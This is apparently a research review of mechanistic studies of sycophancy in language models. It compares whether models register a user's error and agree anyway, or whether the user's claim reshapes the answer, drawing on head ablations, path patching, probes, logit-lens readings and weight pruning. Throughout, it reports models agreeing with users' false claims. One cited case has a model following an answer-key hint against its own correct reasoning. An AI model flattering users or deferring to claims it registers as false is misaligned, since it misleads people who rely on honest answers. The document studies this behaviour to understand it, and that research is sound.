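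No published experiment has filled in this grid. We therefore do not know whether models have a general disposition to help or many separate dispositions to carry out particular instructions, whether they represent a task as worth doing separately from representing it as harmless, or whether such a judgment would affect what they do. The claim that a helpful model is one with little refusal in it has been tested only partially, in two models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the results weighed against it.

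## Evidence that models detect a user's error and agree anyway

Sycophancy is easier to test than helpfulness because a researcher can attribute a plainly false claim to the user and see whether the model agrees. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) distinguishes two explanations for such agreement. The first is blind agreement, in which the model doesn't tell correct beliefs from incorrect ones and simply agrees to please the user. In the second, which Pandey calls registered-but-overridden, the model detects the error with the same parts of the network it uses for any false statement, but later parts produce agreement anyway. Pandey argues for the second explanation, using evidence from twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

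If models detect a user's error and agree anyway, sycophancy divides into judgment and action as refusal does, but the judgment opposes the action. Judging a request harmful pushes a model towards refusing it, while judging a claim false should push it away from agreeing. Sycophancy would then resemble accepting a request despite recognising it as harmful, which Zhao and colleagues had good evidence for only in Llama 2.

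### The same heads in two tasks

Each layer's attention consists of separate heads, each of which reads from earlier tokens in its own way and adds its own vector to the residual stream. Pandey looked for the heads whose output changes most when a claim is wrong in each of two tasks. In the first, a user states a belief and asks "Am I correct?" In the second, the prompt asks whether a statement is true or false, and no user has claimed to believe it. The two tasks use different questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, so no single fact can make a head rank high in both.

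For each head, Pandey took the average output **v** on wrong claims and on right claims at the last token of the prompt, and measured how much the difference adds to the residual stream:

$$w = \lVert W_O(\bar{\mathbf{v}}_{\text{wrong}} - \bar{\mathbf{v}}_{\text{right}})\rVert$$

The matrix $W_O$ converts an attention head's output into a vector in the residual stream. In a model with *N* heads, Pandey compared the top √*N* (rounded up) heads for each task. Two unrelated rankings would share about one head at this cutoff.

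| Model | Heads | Top heads compared | In both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 208 | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 32 | 21 (66%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 34 | 25 (74%) |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 1,600 | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 72 | 57 (79%) |

These figures include the lowest and highest among the twelve models, and the median is 67%. The overlap seems to depend on judging correctness. In Gemma 2 2B, the sycophancy list shared 13 of 15 heads with a different factual task that also required judging correctness, but only 5 of 15 once Pandey removed that judgment. Five is still above chance, so some heads are probably active in almost any task.

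Pandey calls the first ranking a sycophancy ranking, but it compares users who are wrong with users who are right, whatever the model replies. It is therefore closer to measuring judgment than agreement, and the overlap means that a false claim affects the same heads whether or not a user believes it. The account in which models register an error and then override it requires this, but so does any account in which models sometimes correct their users.

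The ranking also ignores direction, so a head could rank high in both tasks while writing vectors that point in different directions. Pandey checked this in six models by comparing the vectors that the top 20 heads wrote in each task. The average cosine similarity ranged from 0.43 to 0.81. All 20 heads were above 0.5 in Gemma 2 2B, but only eight were in Qwen3-8B, where the lowest was −0.27. The case for one shared signal is much stronger in Gemma 2 2B than in most of the other models.

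### What path patching adds

Two tasks could use the same heads for unrelated purposes. Path patching tests this by copying a head's output into only one later component and leaving every other route unchanged, so the experimenter can measure how much each connection contributes to the answer.

In Gemma 2 2B, Pandey measured 275 connections in both tasks, and their effects in one task correlated with their effects in the other at 0.993. In a third task, the model is told to lie. Across the connections shared by all three tasks, the effects in this task correlated with those in each of the other two at 0.973 or higher. In Phi-4, trained by a different company, the correlations were 0.988 to 0.995. Unrelated computations seem unlikely to match this closely.

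However, both main tasks end in a choice between accepting and rejecting a claim, so the shared connections could carry that choice rather than the earlier detection of an error. The causal evidence also varies between models. When Pandey patched heads one at a time and ranked them by their effect on the answer, the top 15 for each task shared ten heads in Gemma 2 2B but only three in Llama 3.1 8B. In the 70-billion-parameter models, tracing connections between heads would have taken too much computing, so Pandey traced only the direct paths from heads to the output.

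### Silencing the shared heads

Setting the output of the 13 shared heads in Gemma 2 2B to zero raised agreement with false claims from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on the true-or-false task barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that these heads control deference and not knowledge. The stable accuracy also rules out the explanation that the changed model affirms everything, because a model that always answers "true" would score 50% if half the statements are false.

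Qwen3-8B scored 50% on the true-or-false task both before and after Pandey silenced its shared heads. If 50% is chance, the model had no accuracy to lose, so the result can't show that its knowledge survived. The replication on Qwen 2.5 32B is the useful one, because accuracy started at 68.5% and was still 67.5% afterward.

Silencing did not always increase agreement either. The table shows the change in the model's preference for agreeing, measured as the difference between the scores of agreement and disagreement words. The last column is a control with random heads whose output matrices have the same size.

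| Model | Shared heads silenced | Matched random heads silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.91 | +0.61 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.45 | +0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.64 | −0.01 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +8.47 | +2.98 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | +0.99 | −0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +4.60 | +0.17 |

In Mistral, removing the shared heads had little more effect than removing random ones. In Qwen3-8B the effect was reversed, and agreement with false claims fell from 100% to 39%. If these heads carried only a signal that the user is wrong, removing them should never make a model agree less.

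A likely explanation is that zeroing a head removes both the part of its output that varies with the claim and the part that stays the same for every prompt. Mean-ablation replaces the output with its average, so it removes only the varying part. In Qwen3-8B, mean-ablation left agreement at 100%, as expected if the model loses an error signal but already agrees every time. The 61-point drop therefore probably came from removing the constant part, which has nothing to do with detecting errors. Mean-ablation also had a clear effect in Gemma 2 2B, so that result doesn't depend on zeroing.

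The Llama 70B results are harder to explain. Mean-ablating the 57 shared heads in Llama 3.1 70B changed agreement by 3.5 points, with a confidence interval from −10 to +17. In Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same base weights but newer training as an assistant, the change was 3 points. Pandey plausibly attributes the Llama 3.1 result to redundancy, since these heads are only 1.1% of the total and others could serve the same function. Pandey attributes the Llama 3.3 result to the low starting rate of 3.5%, but a low starting rate is a poor explanation for a failure to increase, and another intervention on the same model raised the rate by 27 points.

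The results look worse on Pandey's more sensitive test of whether the heads are necessary. It gave +12.9% for Mistral, where the heads were necessary, but −5.2% for Llama 3.1 70B and −20.1% for Llama 3.3 70B, where random heads gave −3.4%. If the heads were redundant, the result should be near zero, not as far in the wrong direction as −20.1%.

The intervention that worked on Llama 3.3 70B was directional ablation, using the difference between prompts where the user is wrong and prompts where the user is right. It removes the signal from the residual stream regardless of which heads wrote it, so redundancy among heads doesn't matter. It raised agreement by 27 points in Llama 3.3 70B, by 10.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B, and from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma 2 27B. At this scale, there is stronger evidence for a direction that opposes agreement than for a small set of indispensable heads.

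### What the shared heads carry

If Gemma can still sort true statements from false ones without the shared heads, those heads can't hold its only judgment of truth. They may hold one of several copies, or a signal closer to the action, such as a push towards rejecting what the user has said.

The words Pandey gets from translating the shared direction suggest that it represents action more than judgment. In Gemma, one end corresponds to "neither", "none" and "nothing", and the other to "yup", "agreed" and "yes". Pandey describes the axis as rejection against endorsement. The measurements also come from the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations grouped by what the model was about to do.

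Opinion questions are a partial check on this. Pandey repeated the head ranking with claims that are neither true nor false, such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza". In five models, many of the same heads ranked high again, but they wrote in a direction almost perpendicular to the factual one (absolute cosine below 0.14). A general push to reject users' claims should have appeared in both kinds of question. The factual direction therefore seems to depend on the claim being true or false, which favours judgment over action. But Pandey built the opinion direction by comparing agreement and disagreement with a contested claim, and the factual one by comparing wrong users with right ones, so part of the difference may come from the method.

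The opinion result also weakens the argument from overlapping heads, because if the same heads can write unrelated directions, finding them in two tasks is little evidence that they carry the same signal in both. The separation between factual and opinion sycophancy may not hold across models. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that the two have distinct representations in Llama 3.1 8B but more unified ones in Gemma 3 12B.

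My best reading of the Gemma results combines the two possibilities.

Some other part of the network computes whether the claim is true, and the shared heads pass that judgment on in a form that matters when a user expects a yes or no. The true-or-false answer can reach the output by other routes. Nobody has tested this directly. A test would have to change the judgment while holding the heads' output fixed.

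### Whether the signal is present when the model agrees

Gemma 2 2B rejected 72 of every 100 false claims, but only 19 with the shared heads silenced. The experiment therefore shows what the heads do when the model rejects a user's false claim. Pandey's hypothesis is about the 28 that the intact model accepted, and it requires the error signal to be present in those cases but overridden. The head rankings can't establish this, because they average over all the false claims, most of which Gemma rejected.

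Some of the 28 may not be sycophantic at all. Pandey counts any agreement with a false claim, without first checking that the model knows the answer. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its true-or-false accuracy is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{2}$$

and Gemma's 69% gives *k* = 38%. On this rough estimate, it couldn't judge most of the claims. Ignorance does seem to make models more agreeable. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, found that Llama 3.1 8B, answering without written reasoning, adopted a user's suggestion 73% of the time when its own answer had been wrong and 51% when it had been right. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) avoids the problem by keeping only questions that the model answers correctly even when the options swap places.

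The best evidence for Pandey's hypothesis may come from Qwen3-8B, the model that behaved strangely under silencing. It agreed with every false claim in the test set. Yet a probe that Pandey trained to tell wrong users from right ones could also tell false statements from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.85. A difference in replies can't easily explain this, since the model agreed with wrong users anyway. So the model contained information that a claim was false while agreeing with it.

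Still, Qwen3-8B also scored 50% when asked directly whether statements were true. It apparently failed to use the information the probe detected even when there was no user to agree with, so its agreement may reflect a general tendency to say yes more than deference. The probe can't show that the model acts on that information.

Pandey also used the logit lens to look for the point of override. This method applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer to see which answer is most likely there. In Gemma 2 2B, the gap between replies that resisted the user and replies that gave in was more than twice as large at layer 19 as at the final layer. This means that the two kinds of reply already differed in the middle layers. Pandey takes the gap as a sign that the model works out the correct answer and then overrides it, but if the model had detected the error equally well in both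 kinds of reply, the gap should have been small at first and grown later. In Llama 3.1 70B, the gap was largest at the final layer, so there was no sign of a separate override.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, used the same lens on multiple-choice exam questions. They added a sentence endorsing a wrong option, such as "I believe the right answer is B", and seven models of about 7 billion parameters chose that option 63.7% of the time on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, the early layers favoured neither answer. Around layers 16 to 19, the model began to favour the correct answer if the prompt contained no opinion, and the user's answer if it contained one.

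Wang and colleagues describe this as an override of learned knowledge. But they also report that the model never forms a strong preference for the correct answer once the user has given an opinion. With no such preference to override, the user's opinion seems more likely to be changing the answer itself. However, the lens only shows which answer a layer favours, and the model could have registered the user's error in some other form.

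Their patching experiment is inconclusive. Copying activations from a prompt without an opinion cut agreement by 36% in Llama, and the reverse swap induced agreement. But they patched layer 32, the model's last, where the answer is nearly complete, so copying the activations mostly copies the answer.

Another of their findings does suggest that the user matters. "I believe" produced more agreement than "They believe" in all seven models, by 13.6% on average. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) proposes a sharper test, which is to check whether a model's answer changes once the user can no longer see the reply. The answer should change if the model was going along with the user without judging the claim correct, but not if the claim had persuaded it.

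Evidence from the same small model also suggests that detection itself is impaired. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026), which mostly analyzes Gemma 2 2B, reports that processes sensitive to contradiction were disrupted when the model gave sycophantic feedback. Both findings could be right, because giving feedback on a user's work is a different task from checking trivia.

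### Conflicting evidence from truth probes

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes for false statements mostly fail to detect sycophantic ones, which they should detect if the model represents what it is agreeing with as false. They asked Llama 3.3 70B science and mathematics questions neutrally, then again as a user who claimed expertise and named an answer, and kept the cases where the model changed its answer to match. Probes trained on one kind of ordinary truth, such as definitions or empirical facts, worked well on the other kinds, but had an AUROC of about 0.55 on sycophantic answers, barely above chance.

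A probe trained on all the kinds of truth, including sycophantic examples, worked well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist but that training on one kind of truth doesn't find them. This is consistent with Pandey's hypothesis but supports it less than a successful transfer would have, because a probe trained on sycophantic examples may have learned to recognise signs of giving in.

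Pandey's findings may conflict with those of Ying and colleagues because they read activations at different times. Pandey read them at the end of the prompt, where they can reflect the user's claim, and Ying and colleagues read them from the model's reply. A model could represent a claim as false when reading it but not when repeating it. This seems more promising than Pandey's explanation, which is that probes fitted to the full residual stream pick up details of one task, while difference-in-means directions keep only what the tasks share. Pandey's appendix describes the probes that transferred as logistic regressions on the residual stream, the same type that Ying and colleagues used.

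*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) also found little overlap between sycophancy and truth. The study tested Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B in a two-turn exchange. The model answers a question correctly, the user replies "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model either stands firm or gives in. Because the first answer has to be correct, ignorance is a less likely explanation for sycophancy here than in Pandey's test.

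Researchers trained a probe on each attention head to predict whether the model would give in to the user. Only 32% of the 32 best heads for predicting this sycophancy were also among the best for a previously published truthful direction, and the average cosine similarity between the sycophancy and truthful directions was −0.22. Steering along the truthful direction made both the first and second answers more accurate but didn't change how often the model gave in. Steering the sycophancy heads lowered that rate from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama, with hardly any change in the accuracy of first answers. In Gemma, the rate fell only from 40.7% to 34.4%.

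These results appear to contradict Pandey's, and Pandey attributes the difference to prompt format. The two-axis example offers a simpler explanation. In Genadi's dialogues the user is always wrong to object, so comparing replies that give in with replies that don't isolates the action. Pandey's comparison of wrong users with right ones mostly isolates the judgment. Judging a user's claim should use the same heads as judging any other claim, whereas a disposition to give in should not. Together, the two studies fit an account that separates judgment from action better than either does alone.

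Genadi's heads and Pandey's also seem to do different things. Pandey's top heads in Gemma 2 2B attended to the same punctuation and template tokens whether the user was right or wrong. Genadi's attended mostly to the user's doubt and the model's own apology, extending a comparison that *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) had made with heads found by path patching. The attention to the apology calls for caution, because a head that attends to "You are absolutely right" may be responding to a concession the model has already begun to make.

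### After training against sycophancy

Zhao and colleagues found that a model still recognizes harmful requests as harmful after fine-tuning makes it accept them. Pandey reports something similar for error detection. Between Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, agreement with false claims fell from 39% to 3.5%, but the number of shared attention heads fell only from 57 to 51 of 72.

Pandey then ran a controlled version with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one reply in a pair over the other. The preferred replies corrected users who were wrong and agreed with users who were right. Agreement with false claims fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral 7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma 2 2B. Probes trained on the user task transferred to true-or-false statements about as well as before. Their AUROC went from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma. Training on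 the same prompts with shuffled preferences changed the AUROC by at most 0.002.

The parallel with refusal is loose. A model fine-tuned to accept harmful requests no longer needs to judge harm, so it is informative that the judgment survives. But a model that has learned to correct only the users who are wrong needs error detection more than before, so we would expect the signal to survive whichever hypothesis was true of the original model. Zephyr 7B, which other developers trained from Mistral 7B, is a closer match. It was 3.6 times as sycophantic as Mistral, yet the correlation between the two head rankings stayed at 0.85.

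Pandey says that training masks the circuit without removing it, and points out that ablating the direction had a larger effect in Llama 3.3 than in Llama 3.1. But adding each effect to the model's starting rate of agreement gives about 50% for Llama 3.1 and 31% for Llama 3.3. The newer model was still less sycophantic with the error signal removed, so its training must have changed something else as well. That may be how firmly the model holds its own answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that later training changes this far more than it changes how far a user's claim moves the model.

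Other work supports persistence in a weaker sense. In *Shaping &amp; Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), penalizing the use of a sycophancy direction kept sycophancy from rising during training. A probe could still read the concept afterwards but had to be refitted, so the information survived, though perhaps in a different form. Ying and colleagues found a clearer change. Probes for ordinary truths detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, which had not been trained as assistants, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

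Error detection probably comes from pretraining. Pandey found that 7 of the top 15 heads were already shared in a base version of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The tendency to give in may also come from pretraining. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo report that base models from four families abandon correct answers in the same pattern as their chat versions, and that training as an assistant partly reduces this tendency.

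## Evidence that a user's claim changes the answer itself

Base models also abandon correct answers, even though nobody has trained them to please users. A rival account of sycophancy explains this easily. It holds that a model treats the user's claim as information and combines it with the rest of the prompt to work out its answer. The claim would then change the answer while the model is still forming it, so there would be no finished correct judgment to overrule.

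*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) borrows a similar distinction from psychology. In 1955, Deutsch and Gerard separated normative influence, where people yield to keep the peace, from informational influence, where they yield because they are unsure and think the other person knows better. In language models, only normative influence involves anything like a disposition to please.

### One question in three versions

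In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Sixing Chen and colleagues (September 2026) traced the effect of a user's opinion through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used multiple-choice questions, mostly from science and medicine, and wrote three versions of each. Every prompt ends partway through the model's reply, at "I believe the answer is (", so the next token is the letter of its answer.

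In one question, the right answer is helium and the user wrongly favours hydrogen.

| Prompt | Helium's letter | Hydrogen's letter | User's opinion | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | D | B | None | D (helium) |
| Deceptive | D | B | The answer is B | B (hydrogen) |
| Label-swapped | B | D | None | B (helium) |

The model's answer changes from D to B in both altered prompts, but only the deceptive prompt contains an opinion. The label-swapped prompt shows what happens inside the model when it correctly answers with a different letter. Any internal change that appears only with the deceptive prompt must therefore come from the opinion.

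Chen and colleagues found that at least one wrong opinion changed Llama's answer on 32.8% of the questions it reliably got right without one.

They then copied the last token's residual stream from the plain run into each of the other runs, one layer at a time, and measured how far the answer returned to D. If Δ is the model's score for D minus its score for B, the measure is

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{altered}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}}-\Delta_{\text{altered}}}$$

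where "altered" means the deceptive or label-swapped run without patching. A value of 0 means that patching had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the preference for D.

In the label-swapped run, patching Llama had almost no effect through layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17. In the deceptive run, patching began to restore D from about layer 12. Something in the last token's stream was therefore pushing the model towards B several layers before it retrieved any answer. Chen and colleagues call the early step opinion registration and the later one answer retrieval.

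The logit lens gave the same timing for retrieval. At layer 16 of the plain run, the right answer, helium, had a probability of 0.23 among the four options, which is about chance. So the lens shows no preference for helium at the last token when the user's preference for hydrogen arrives there. The later layers then retrieve hydrogen because of the user's opinion.

### Heads that carry the opinion and heads that fetch the answer

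Patching one attention head at a time revealed two groups. Some heads before layer 17 affected the deceptive run but had little effect on the label-swapped run. Chen and colleagues call these opinion heads. From layer 17 on, the heads that affected one run also affected the other (a correlation of 0.85), so they seem to retrieve whichever answer the model is going to give.

In Llama, a few opinion heads produce most of the effect. On questions where the model always agreed with the user, replacing the outputs of four of these heads with their outputs from the plain run cut agreement to 13.5%. The effect is spread across more heads in the other models, where doing the same with ten heads left agreement at 18.6% in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma.

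The opinion heads do more than copy an option's letter. Eight of the ten strongest were the same when the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" without naming it, and eight were the same for questions with no listed options. The heads apparently carry something like "the answer the user favours", which means little outside its own prompt, rather than the answer itself. When Chen and colleagues copied head outputs from one question into an unrelated one, the retrieval heads made the first question's wrong answer much more likely in the second, but the opinion heads had only about a fifth of that effect.

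Probes showed that the opinion heads in the deceptive run strongly encoded the user's answer but not the correct answer. This fits the rival account well, because a pointer to the user's answer doesn't include a judgment of whether that answer is right.

Bare doubt works differently from a claim. When the user said only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", just four of the ten strongest early heads in Llama were the same as for a claim. Several of the others encoded the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it. "Overriding" seems a more apt description here, because the model gives the right answer before moving away from it. Genadi and colleagues studied this kind of doubt, while Pandey studied users who state a belief, which may be another reason they found different heads.

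### Whether the right answer is lost

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) argue in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* that an authoritative claim erases the right answer. They added hints to medical exam questions, attributing the same wrong answer to people with different levels of training. When they attributed it to a board-certified physician, accuracy fell to 15% in Llama 3.1 8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma 2 9B. Attributing it to a first-year medical student had far less effect.

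Joswin and colleagues trained probes to identify the correct letter from prompts without hints, then applied them to prompts with hints. On the questions where the physician changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy dropped from above 90% to about 5% near layer 28, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

When a model answers correctly without a hint, the correct letter is also the letter it is about to give, so a probe trained on these cases may learn to predict the model's answer instead of detecting its judgment about what is right. Such a probe would score far below chance once the model switched to the hinted letter, so a score that low is not enough to conclude that the hint erased the model's judgment.

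In an example from the same study, Gemma reasoned correctly about a diabetic patient's urine values both with and without the physician's hint. The hint changed only the option Gemma chose, which then contradicted its reasoning.

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the right answer remains available. The researchers placed a persuasive passage before the options. In Llama 3, the attention head with the largest effect was in layer 17, where Chen and colleagues found retrieval beginning in Llama 3.1 8B. This head copies whichever option it attends to. Restoring only its attention to what it was without the passage raised the probability of the correct option by 42 percentage points, while replacing its whole output raised it by 47. Persuasion therefore works mostly by changing what the head attends to.

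Sun and colleagues also trained a small correction to what attracts the attention of such heads, which raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points across four models. The correction couldn't have done this if the passage had erased the right answer. The correct option's tokens must still carry information that marks it as the one to choose, even though the heads don't move that information to the last token.

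*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) reports that even when a model gave in on the first turn of a conversation, it picked the true statement over 95% of the time when asked separately. Ignorance is therefore an unlikely explanation for giving in. But the result doesn't show whether the model made the same judgment during the conversation, which is what the two accounts dispute.

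### Whose claim it is and who sees the reply

If a model treats a user's claim as information, the same claim should also influence its answer when it comes from someone else. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (October 2026) tested this on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly, added a sentence supporting a wrong option and varied the source of that sentence.

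Experts, textbooks and lookup tools influenced the models much more than the user did. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. In another test, a credible source and the user supported different wrong answers, and models that changed their answer sided more often with the source. Models eager to please the user would have sided with the user more often. However, an unsupported claim had more influence coming from the user than from an acquaintance with no credentials.

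This account fits less well with the evidence on users' own credentials. Wang and colleagues had users introduce themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts, which changed agreement by at most 4.4% in any of seven models. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, responded strongly to a third party's credentials in Joswin's study. The comparison isn't exact, because Wang's users gave their opinion before the question and Joswin's hints came after it. Still, the influence of other people's claims may depend on how reliable those people seem, while the influence of users' claims stays roughly fixed.

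Shapira and colleagues next told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's wrong claim moved the answers by a similar amount in both cases. Separate checks confirmed that the models understood who the audience was and could use that information in another task where it affected their score.

This is good evidence against the idea that models agree to win approval from whoever is watching, but weaker evidence against the idea that they agree out of habit. A model that was rewarded for agreeing during training might agree whenever a user states a belief, regardless of the audience. The prompts in both conditions also told the models that only factual correctness would count, which may have reduced any incentive to please. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) argues that social pressure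 does affect models, and notes that few earlier experiments varied how public an answer was or who would evaluate it.

Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When a credible source made the same suggestions, the rates were 27% and 98%, so Opus 5's lower rate with users may partly reflect a general reluctance to adopt suggestions rather than less sycophancy. These rates include both harmful and useful changes, because on half of the questions the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right.

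Opus 5 therefore seems less likely to change its answer in general. Its two rates differ by only 6 points, while Sonnet 5's differ by 20, so Sonnet 5's answers depended more on whether a claim came from a user or a reliable source. A benchmark that tested only wrong claims from users would not measure this difference, and Opus 5 would rank as plainly better.

Two models could differ in this way just because one holds its first answers more firmly. To reduce that problem, Shapira and colleagues also used system prompts to warn individual models against agreeing with users. As a model followed users less, it usually followed credible sources less too. The two declines had a correlation of 0.87 across the four commercial models.

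### Removing a thousand weights

The two behaviours might fall together without depending on the same parts of the network. To test this, Shapira and colleagues collected 512 examples each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B giving in to a user. For every weight *w* in the attention and MLP matrices, they estimated how much setting it to zero would raise the loss ℓ on the sycophantic reply, which means making that reply less likely:

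$$-w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions. Of the remaining weights, they set the 1,000 with the highest scores, about one in ten million, to zero. None of the examples used to choose these weights involved a source other than the user.

The rate of giving in on new questions fell from 57% to 38% in Llama and from 51% to 29% in Qwen. Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Scores on most general tests changed little, and the models could still learn arbitrary labels from examples in a prompt.

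But they also became less responsive to good corrections. The table shows how far a claim moved the log-odds of the answer it supported, before and after pruning.

| Claim | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| User supports a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| Reliable source supports a wrong answer | 6.49 → 3.88 | 24.97 → 15.91 |
| Reliable source supports the right answer | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

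In Llama, pruning reduced the effect of a user's wrong claim by 35% and the effect of a useful correction by 53%, so it damaged the desirable behaviour more than the undesirable one. In Qwen, the reductions were 42% and 25%, respectively. Pruning weakened useful updating in both models, but by different amounts, and a more selective method might weaken it less.

Shapira and colleagues then chose weights again using only claims from reliable sources. The new set shared 39% of its weights with the sycophancy set in Llama and 30% in Qwen. A set chosen for factual recall shared about 1%. Repeating the sycophancy selection with fresh examples gave overlaps of 85% and 70%, so the overlap with the reliable-source set is a little under half of what two selections for the same behaviour would produce. Some of the sycophancy weights may therefore be specific to claims from users.

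The results for doubt partly match Chen's. In Llama, pruning reduced the effect of a user's wrong suggestion by 35%, but it reduced the effect of a user doubting the right answer by only 11%. We might expect this if separate heads process doubt. In Qwen, pruning reduced both effects by similar amounts.

### Where the two accounts conflict

The accounts disagree most clearly if overriding means that a model first settles on the right answer and then changes it. In that case, the right answer should appear before the user's opinion takes effect, but Chen and colleagues found the opposite order in Llama. Wang's finding that a strong preference for the correct answer never forms is also evidence against this kind of overriding.

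In some other settings, models do reach an answer and then override it. Pandey cites work by Halawi and colleagues in which models were given examples with false labels. The middle layers computed the right answer before later heads copied the wrong label. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes reasoning models that work out the right answer at length, then follow a hint to a different one. In one case, the written reasoning identified option B as medically correct, but the reply gave D because the prompt had presented D as the answer key's choice. Written reasoning gives a model room to complete a judgment before abandoning it. However, a hint about an answer key also indicates what a grader will accept, so following it isn't quite the same as agreeing with a user.

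Pandey's claim doesn't require the model to have already found the right answer. Someone can be sure that Sydney isn't the capital of Australia without being able to recall Canberra. Similarly, a model could carry a signal that the user's claim is wrong before it retrieves the right answer, or without ever retrieving it. The logit lens would miss such a signal.

The two studies also make different comparisons. Pandey compares wrong users with right ones, which mostly isolates the judgment. Chen compares a wrong opinion with no opinion, which works well for finding what carries the opinion but can't isolate a response to its being false. Chen and colleagues suggest that the heads Pandey found probably reflect truthfulness, not opinion, which seems right and is compatible with Pandey's findings.

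The task also matters, because a model asked "Am I correct?" has to judge the user's claim, while Chen's prompts require it to answer a question. It could answer without evaluating the claim, so error detection might be strong in the first task and weak in the second.

### An experiment on one model

Both studies include Llama 3.1 8B, so one experiment on that model could distinguish between the accounts. The experimenter would choose free-form questions that the model answers correctly when asked neutrally, add a wrong opinion to some and a right opinion to others, and keep only the replies that agree with the user. As in the two-axis example, comparing sycophantic with genuine agreement isolates the judgment, so this would test whether the error signal is present when the model agrees with a wrong opinion.

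A second measurement would look for the right answer. The experimenter could copy the last token's stream from just before retrieval begins into an unrelated question and check whether the first question's right answer becomes more likely. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) sorts false replies in a similar way, classing the truth as suppressed if the correct token ranks high in an internal readout and as not represented if the token doesn't appear there. Both methods need a comparison with plausible wrong answers that nobody mentioned, since those might also rank high.

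| What happens when the model agrees with a wrong user | Error signal | Right answer before retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| It overrules a finished answer | Present | Present |
| It overrules an error signal | Present | Absent |
| The claim changes the answer unopposed | Absent | Absent |

If the signal is there, the experimenter would strengthen it while holding the output of the opinion heads fixed. If the model then agreed with the user less often, that would mean the signal works against the user's claim but is normally too weak to change the answer. If agreement stayed the same, that would mean the model registers the error but doesn't use it.

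The middle row seems the most likely for Llama because it fits the timing Chen found and the attention heads Pandey identified. But there is little evidence that the signal persists during agreement, and most of it comes from Pandey's probe on Qwen3-8B.

### What remains of a disposition to please

Much of factual sycophancy doesn't require a disposition to please. The action disposition behind it may be a general readiness to use claims in the prompt, which a model also needs in order to accept corrections. What remains to explain is the extra influence that a claim has because it is the user's. *BASIL* (2025) offers a way to measure this. With *L* for the log-odds that the model gives a claim, the total shift splits into two parts:

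$$L_{\text{user}}-L_{\text{neutral}}=(L_{\text{third party}}-L_{\text{neutral}})+(L_{\text{user}}-L_{\text{third party}})$$

The effect of a user's claim is the effect of anyone holding the belief plus any extra effect of the user holding it. Only the extra effect could reflect a disposition to please the user in particular. Wang found that "I believe" produces more agreement than "They believe", which suggests that the extra effect often increases agreement.

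Training as an assistant may increase the influence of stated opinions. Chen and colleagues found that seven of the ten strongest opinion heads in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B were also among the ten strongest in the base version. But the chat model's ten strongest had more than twice the average effect that the same heads had in the base model, while the retrieval heads hardly changed. This seems at odds with Kumarappan and Mujoo's finding that such training partly reduces the tendency to give in. The increase is also hard to interpret as learning to please users, because the prompts asserted the wrong answer without attributing it to a user. Training a model to give more weight to its prompt could have the same effect.

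The best evidence that models do something like pleasing the user comes from cases where the user expresses a wish. Shapira and colleagues tested statements such as "I really want the answer to be B", which give no reason to think that B is correct. They also tested a system prompt that told the model not to be overly agreeable and to consider whether a claim was correct. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model gave the answer the user wanted, first without the system prompt and then with it.

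| What the user offers | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| A wish | 57.7 → 4.3 | 73.6 → 41.8 |
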